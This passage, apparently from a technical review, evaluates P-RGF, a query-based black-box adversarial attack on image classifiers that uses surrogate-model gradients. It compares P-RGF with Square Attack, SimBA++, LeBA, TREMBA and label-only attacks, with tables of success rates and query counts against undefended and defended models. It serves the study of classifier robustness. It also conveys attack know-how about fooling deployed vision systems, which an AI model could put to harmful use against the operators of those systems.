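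The formula for the weight may matter even less for gradient averaging. Dong and colleagues explain in an appendix that their implementation uses the formula for μ* only to decide whether to sample. To combine the two estimates, it weights them by the target's measured slopes along the surrogate's gradient and along the finished RGF estimate. On the defended targets without the data-dependent prior, gradient averaging fooled 8 to 15 percentage points more images than P-RGF under ℓ2, as one would expect from its lower estimation error. With that prior, P-RGF did slightly better on all three.

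Reviewer 2 also objected that estimating α might take many queries or be unreliable. The estimate takes few queries, and these are already included in the totals, according to the 2022 paper. To test reliability, the authors gave P-RGF the true length of the gradient instead of the estimate. In the NeurIPS reply's figures, this changed the average number of queries from 745 to 768 on Inception-v3, from 521 to 501 on VGG-16 and from 452 to 427 on ResNet-50. Knowing the exact length would thus save at most about 6% of queries.

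### Better surrogates and smaller images

The choice of surrogate matters more than any of these refinements. Dong and colleagues replaced the ResNet-152 surrogate with Inception-v4 and found that a surrogate works best on a target from its own family. P-RGF's average number of queries fell from 745 to 673 on Inception-v3 but rose from 265 to 386 on ResNet-50.

Using several surrogates helped much more, as long as the attacker weighted them by slopes measured on the target:

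| Surrogates for P-RGF | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 98.1% / 745 | 99.6% / 331 | 99.6% / 265 |
| ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, equal weights | 98.2% / 592 | 99.7% / 290 | 99.8% / 282 |
| ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, measured weights | 99.1% / 348 | 99.9% / 163 | 99.6% / 151 |
| The same two and Inception-ResNet-v2, measured weights | 99.5% / 198 | 100.0% / 93 | 99.9% / 103 |

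With equal weights, the attack on ResNet-50 needed slightly more queries using ResNet-152 and Inception-v4 together than using ResNet-152 alone. Measured weights roughly halved the number of queries on every target. With three surrogates, P-RGF needed about 85% to 88% fewer queries than RGF.

The second dataset was CIFAR-10, whose images have only 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 input values. Dong and colleagues attacked three classifiers on all 10,000 test images, with a Wide ResNet as the surrogate. Under ℓ2, P-RGF needed 42% to 56% fewer queries than RGF, and both methods succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. Under ℓ∞, the surrogate raised the success rate slightly, for instance from 98.4% to 99.6% on a ResNet-50.

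The adaptive weight looked less important on CIFAR-10. Against ResNet-50 under ℓ2, P-RGF averaged 268 queries with λ* and 290 with λ fixed at 0.05. Gradient averaging needed 173, a much larger advantage than it had on ImageNet.

### The missing transfer-only comparison

Neither the 2019 tables nor the 2022 tables for undefended targets include a transfer-only attack. The omission is surprising because the low success rate of such attacks is half of the argument for P-RGF. Testing one would also take only one query per image.

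While attacking Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues measured how closely various gradient estimates matched the true gradient. Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the transfer gradient, the direction that a transfer-only attack follows. A well-chosen fixed weight gave a closer match than either λ = 1 or ordinary RGF, and the adaptive weight gave the closest. The cosine similarities were all low, roughly 0.01 to 0.025. Reviewer 1 doubted that such estimates could be useful, but the attack results show that they are.

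The NeurIPS reply also shows how these cosines change during an attack. The transfer gradient is most useful at the start and becomes less useful later, and the average λ* falls with it. P-RGF's estimate keeps a higher cosine with the true gradient. This supports the argument that an attacker needs feedback from the target, especially in the later steps. It doesn't show how many images a transfer-only attack would have succeeded on before the decline mattered.

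That number could be large when several surrogates are available. With three surrogates, P-RGF needed a median of 50 queries on Inception-v3 and 40 on the other two targets. A single round of sampling takes 50 queries on top of those for estimating α, so at least half of the successful attacks never sampled. Those attacks followed the surrogates throughout and used the target only to weight them and check their direction.

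## Later tests of the method and the idea

In *BlackboxBench* (2023), Zheng, Yan and colleagues compared 29 query-based and 30 transfer-only attacks in one codebase. Sixteen of the query-based attacks use scores, and five of those also use a surrogate: P-RGF, Subspace Attack, BASES, CG-Attack and MCG. The query-based attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image, or 100,000 if targeted. The limits on changes to the image were tight, at 0.03 under the ℓ∞ norm and 3 under ℓ2.

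MCG came first among the score-based attacks, and Zheng and colleagues describe P-RGF's performance as "remarkably comparable". MCG uses a neural network to generate the change to the image, and retrains its surrogate on the target's answers as the attack proceeds. MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack reached the highest success rates with the fewest queries. Subspace Attack, which searches only among surrogate gradients, was not among them, so using a surrogate is not enough by itself to match the leading attacks.

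The ranking is not fully independent, because Baoyuan Wu, the benchmark's senior author, also co-authored MCG and has published with members of the P-RGF team. The ranking leaves out RGF, so readers can't tell how much of P-RGF's position comes from the surrogate. The published overview covers only one ImageNet target, ResNet-50, which is a favourable one for P-RGF.

The strongest competing method without a surrogate was Square Attack, the best of the random-search methods. It doesn't estimate a gradient. It changes a square patch at a random place in the image, keeps the change if the target model's loss moves in the direction the attacker wants, and otherwise tries another patch.

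Zheng and colleagues write that the four leading surrogate attacks beat all others at every limit on the size of the change, but their figures show ties at the tightest and loosest limits. At the tightest, 1/255 under ℓ∞, MCG and Square Attack shared the highest success rate, 31%. At the loosest, 32/255, every attack except NES succeeded on every image. In untargeted attacks at the standard limit, almost all the methods eventually reached a high success rate, so the surrogate's main advantage there was speed.

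### Newer architectures and defences

The ImageNet classifiers in the P-RGF papers are all older convolutional networks. The benchmark adds ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Zheng and colleagues measure how hard a model is to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. For most attacks, this ratio was higher on the two newer models than on ResNet-50 or VGG-19. Plots of the models' decision boundaries suggest that this is because the newer models divide the space around an image into larger, less fragmented regions, so the image has to move further to change class.

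Newer targets also make it harder to choose a surrogate. Zheng and colleagues tested transfer-only attacks on 144 pairs of models from four families. Adversarial examples transferred fairly well within a family, but unevenly between families. They transferred well in both directions between ConvNeXt and Swin, a transformer, despite the models' different designs. An attacker therefore can't predict how useful a surrogate will be from its architecture alone, which supports measuring its usefulness on the target, as P-RGF does.

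Transfer between normally and adversarially trained models was generally extremely low, even when the two had the same architecture. The P-RGF team had run into the same problem with ResNet-152.

The benchmark ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries against defended models. Adversarial training lowered success rates without changing the number of queries much. Adding random noise to each input mostly made attacks take more queries. A third defence, AAA, which alters the scores to lead attackers in the wrong direction, reduced success rates within relatively few queries. The MCG attack did best, losing only 10% to 15% of its success rate. P-RGF has a specific weakness against defences like AAA because it uses the scores both to estimate the gradient and to set how much weight to give the surrogate's gradient.

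### P-RGF against Square Attack and a transfer-only attack

An earlier test covers more targets and includes RGF. In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), Yang, Jiang and colleagues ran the P-RGF team's code on the same 1,000 images, again with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the original ℓ2 limit of about 16.4 and at most 10,000 queries. They also tested TIMI, a transfer-only attack, which is a type of attack the original experiments left out.

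TIMI follows the surrogate's gradient, but it carries over part of the direction from earlier steps and blurs the gradient so that the result depends less on exact pixel positions. The table gives success rates and the average number of queries over successful attacks. As before, (D) marks the data-dependent prior.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
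|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMI | 49.0% | 68.6% | 51.3% | 44.3% | 44.5% |
| RGF | 97.7% / 1,314 | 97.5% / 1,340 | 99.7% / 823 | 93.2% / 1,860 | 85.6% / 2,135 |
| P-RGF | 97.6% / 751 | 98.7% / 230 | 99.9% / 686 | 96.5% / 1,096 | 88.9% / 1,380 |
| P-RGF (D) | 99.0% / 637 | 99.3% / 271 | 99.8% / 393 | 98.3% / 914 | 93.6% / 1,365 |
| Square Attack | 99.4% / 352 | 99.8% / 401 | 100.0% / 142 | 98.3% / 476 | 94.9% / 670 |
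| SimBA | 97.8% / 875 | 99.6% / 874 | 100.0% / 423 | 96.2% / 1,150 | 92.0% / 1,516 |
| SimBA+ | 98.2% / 725 | 99.7% / 717 | 100.0% / 366 | 96.8% / 946 | 92.5% / 1,235 |
| SimBA++ | 99.2% / 296 | 99.9% / 187 | 99.9% / 166 | 98.3% / 420 | 95.8% / 555 |
| LeBA | 99.4% / 244 | 99.9% / 179 | 99.9% / 146 | 98.7% / 347 | 96.6% / 514 |

P-RGF again needed fewer queries than RGF, but the reduction varied widely. It was 43% on Inception-v3, the same as in the original paper. It was 83% on ResNet-50 and only 17% on VGG-16, compared with 61% and 56% in the original paper. ResNet-50 belongs to the same family as the surrogate, and TIMI also transferred best to it. On the two harder targets, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, the surrogate cut queries by 41% and 35%. It also raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points on each, more than on any undefended ImageNet target in the original ℓ2 tests.

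The transfer-only results support the P-RGF team's argument that an attacker needs feedback from the target. A single image from TIMI, which took one query, fooled the target about half the time, while P-RGF succeeded on between 89% and 99.9% of images.

Square Attack is a more serious challenge because it needs no surrogate. Its success rate matched or exceeded that of P-RGF with the data-dependent prior on all five targets, and it needed 45% to 64% fewer queries on every target except ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, P-RGF needed fewer queries, even with each failure counted as 10,000 queries, which gives averages of about 339 for P-RGF and 421 for Square Attack. This helps to reconcile the test with *BlackboxBench*, whose overview uses ResNet-50 as the target, although the two also differ in their limits on the change.

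### Better uses for the same surrogate

The benefit of a surrogate depends on how the attacker uses it, as the last four rows of the table show. SimBA is a query-only attack that alters one randomly chosen spot at a time and keeps the alteration if it helps. SimBA+ instead chooses spots where the surrogate's gradient is large, which cut the number of queries by 14% to 19%. SimBA++ also alternates these trials with runs of TIMI, which cut the number by a further 55% to 74%.

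So most of the benefit came from running a complete transfer attack on the surrogate and then correcting it on the target. Yang and colleagues suggest that TIMI gives the search a good starting point and that alternating the two attacks helps each avoid getting stuck. With the same surrogate, SimBA++ needed fewer queries than either version of P-RGF on every target.

LeBA, their full method, retrains the surrogate during the attack, whereas P-RGF only adjusts how much it relies on a fixed one. Each query shows how a small alteration changed the target's score, and LeBA adjusts the surrogate until its gradient predicts those changes. This saved another 5% to 18% of queries. With its weights then fixed, the retrained surrogate also cut the average on Inception-v3 from 183 to 151 queries on a second set of 1,000 images.

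The results on defended models weaken one argument for P-RGF. The original experiments had shown large gains in success over RGF on such models. Yang and colleagues tested three defended versions of Inception-v3:

| Attack | JPEG compression | Guided denoiser | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMI | 48.2% | 39.3% | 39.2% |
| RGF | 74.4% / 847 | 22.0% / 2,419 | 87.6% / 2,095 |
| P-RGF (D) | 94.8% / 751 | 82.6% / 1,588 | 98.4% / 1,093 |
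| Square Attack | 98.8% / 342 | 98.2% / 393 | 98.5% / 388 |
| LeBA | 98.8% / 273 | 98.8% / 344 | 98.9% / 355 |

P-RGF again did far better than RGF, but here it also used the data-dependent prior, so the improvement can't be attributed to the surrogate alone. But Square Attack succeeded on at least 98% of images against all three defences, with fewer than 400 queries on average. The original gains may therefore partly reflect RGF's weakness against these defences. Square Attack's changes are much larger than RGF's test steps, so they are harder for a defence to erase.

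*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, collects figures that support the same conclusion. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3 and 73 on ResNet-50, while P-RGF needed 812 and 388. These numbers come from separate papers, so they are weaker evidence than a test under shared conditions.

The survey also includes results for P-RGF from the paper that introduced TREMBA, another attack that uses a surrogate. TREMBA trains a generator on the surrogate, then searches the generator's internal space, which is much smaller than the space of images, for a change that fools the target. On a ResNet-34, TREMBA averaged 27 queries and P-RGF averaged 328. For targeted attacks, the averages were 443 and 5,498. Both attacks succeeded on at least 98% of images in each case, and TREMBA used about a twelfth as many queries as P-RGF.

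In their survey, Mahmood and Rathbun warn against comparing success rates from papers with different rules. For ℓ2 attacks on Inception-v3, their table lists P-RGF at 98.1% with 745 queries and Square Attack at 92.2% with 1,100, but P-RGF was allowed larger perturbations, with an ℓ2 limit of about 16.4 compared with 5 for Square Attack. Their system for labelling such differences isn't reliable either, since it marks P-RGF as having no query limit although the original experiments stopped at 10,000.

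### A better prior inside P-RGF

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to improve the attack by keeping P-RGF but changing the direction it takes from the surrogate model. They studied targeted attacks, in which an ordinary surrogate gradient transfers poorly.

An ordinary attack uses only the surrogate's final output. Inkawhich and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise each class from the surrogate's intermediate layers. Their attack changes the image so that it resembles the desired class at five of those layers as well as at the output. They reasoned that two networks may share intermediate features even when their final decision boundaries differ.

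They ran ten steps on the surrogate alone, then five steps in which P-RGF used the same kind of direction as its prior. For comparison they repeated the procedure with a standard momentum attack that uses only the surrogate's output. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, the targeted success rates were as follows, with the standard prior first and the feature-based prior second:

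| Queries allowed | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% / 57.9% | 1.5% / 43.5% | 0.1% / 22.9% |
| 100 | 5.5% / 70.5% | 3.3% / 60.3% | 2.1% / 35.5% |
| 500 | 7.5% / 81.2% | 6.2% / 77.3% | 4.2% / 56.8% |
| 2,000 | 14.9% / 92.9% | 16.9% / 93.4% | 12.3% / 85.5% |

The gap is very large and widens on all three targets as the attacker gets more queries. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the feature-based version reached a success rate of 93% to 97% after 2,000 queries. The value of feedback is clearest with MobileNetV2, where the transfer attack alone succeeded on fewer than a quarter of images and 2,000 queries raised that to 85.5%.

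However, the test doesn't isolate the prior's effect. The feature-based attack has already produced a much better image by the time P-RGF starts, so some of the later advantage must come from that head start. Inkawhich and colleagues report no run that continues from the same image with plain RGF.

### When the attacker lacks the target's training data

In the original ImageNet experiments, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same photographs and 1,000 classes. A real attacker may not have such a surrogate, because companies often keep their training data private. If the shared data makes the two models' gradients more alike, the experiments overstate how many queries P-RGF would save in practice.

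Inkawhich and colleagues tested how much transfer depends on shared data. They built two 15-class datasets, A and B, from ImageNet. These share ten classes but no images. For example, both have a "bird" class, but with different species. A third dataset, C, has 20 classes and covers more of ImageNet. The surrogate was always a ResNet-50 and the target a DenseNet-121. In each cell, the first number is the share of images that the target misclassified in any way, and the second is the share it assigned to the class the attacker wanted.

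| Surrogate trained on | Target trained on | Standard attack | Feature-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 33.5% / 21.4% | 81.8% / 78.5% |
| A | B | 37.8% / 11.7% | 77.0% / 63.1% |
| All of ImageNet | B | 16.4% / 3.3% | 48.8% / 36.3% |
| All of ImageNet | All of ImageNet | 44.7% / 3.0% | 90.9% / 57.9% |
| A | All of ImageNet | 29.2% / 0.9% | 59.3% / 12.6% |
| C | All of ImageNet | 35.3% / 2.7% | 81.1% / 23.9% |

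Removing the overlap in images cut the standard attack's targeted success rate from 21.4% to 11.7%, but it didn't reduce the overall share of misclassified images, which is closer to what P-RGF's untargeted experiments measure. A mismatch in classes weakened the attack more. Even a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet, including every image in dataset B, transferred poorly to a target that sorted those images into 15 broad groups.

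All of these were transfer-only attacks, so they don't show how many more queries P-RGF would need. P-RGF should degrade less because it doesn't depend on the surrogate alone. Its performance would probably move toward RGF's, with a few extra queries per step for checking the surrogate. P-RGF's formula also doesn't address a mismatch in classes. To compute the surrogate's gradient, the attacker needs a loss for the image's correct label, but the surrogate may not have that label. The attacker would then have to choose a substitute class or use a different loss.

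### Surrogates under label-only access

Many real systems return only a predicted class, which rules out P-RGF. Surrogates still seem to help, though. Zheng and colleagues compared 13 label-only attacks. CISA, which uses a surrogate, had the highest success rate and needed the fewest queries on average in all four combinations of norm and goal.

CISA first runs a transfer attack on the surrogate to find an image that the target misclassifies. It then moves that image closer to the original, using the surrogate's gradients to guide the steps and the results of earlier queries to adjust their size. SimBA++ also uses the surrogate for both the starting point and later guidance. In the benchmark, CISA's biggest advantage came early in the search, when it shrank the change to the image faster than any other attack. The benchmark doesn't test CISA without the surrogate, so part of its lead may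 come from the rest of its design.

RGF can also be used when the attacker sees only the target's labels. An attack called OPT measures the distance from the original image to the target's decision boundary along a given direction, using binary search to find where the label changes. Because this distance varies continuously with the direction, OPT can use RGF to search for the direction in which the boundary is closest. Each measurement takes several queries, so a successor, Sign-OPT, uses a single query per test direction to learn only whether the distance rises or falls.

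Neither attack did well in the benchmark. Their changes to the image remained large even after many queries, and against defended models they often failed on every image. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* starts from this family of attacks and adds surrogate gradients to the directions the attacker tests. This addition is the closest label-only equivalent of the step from RGF to P-RGF.
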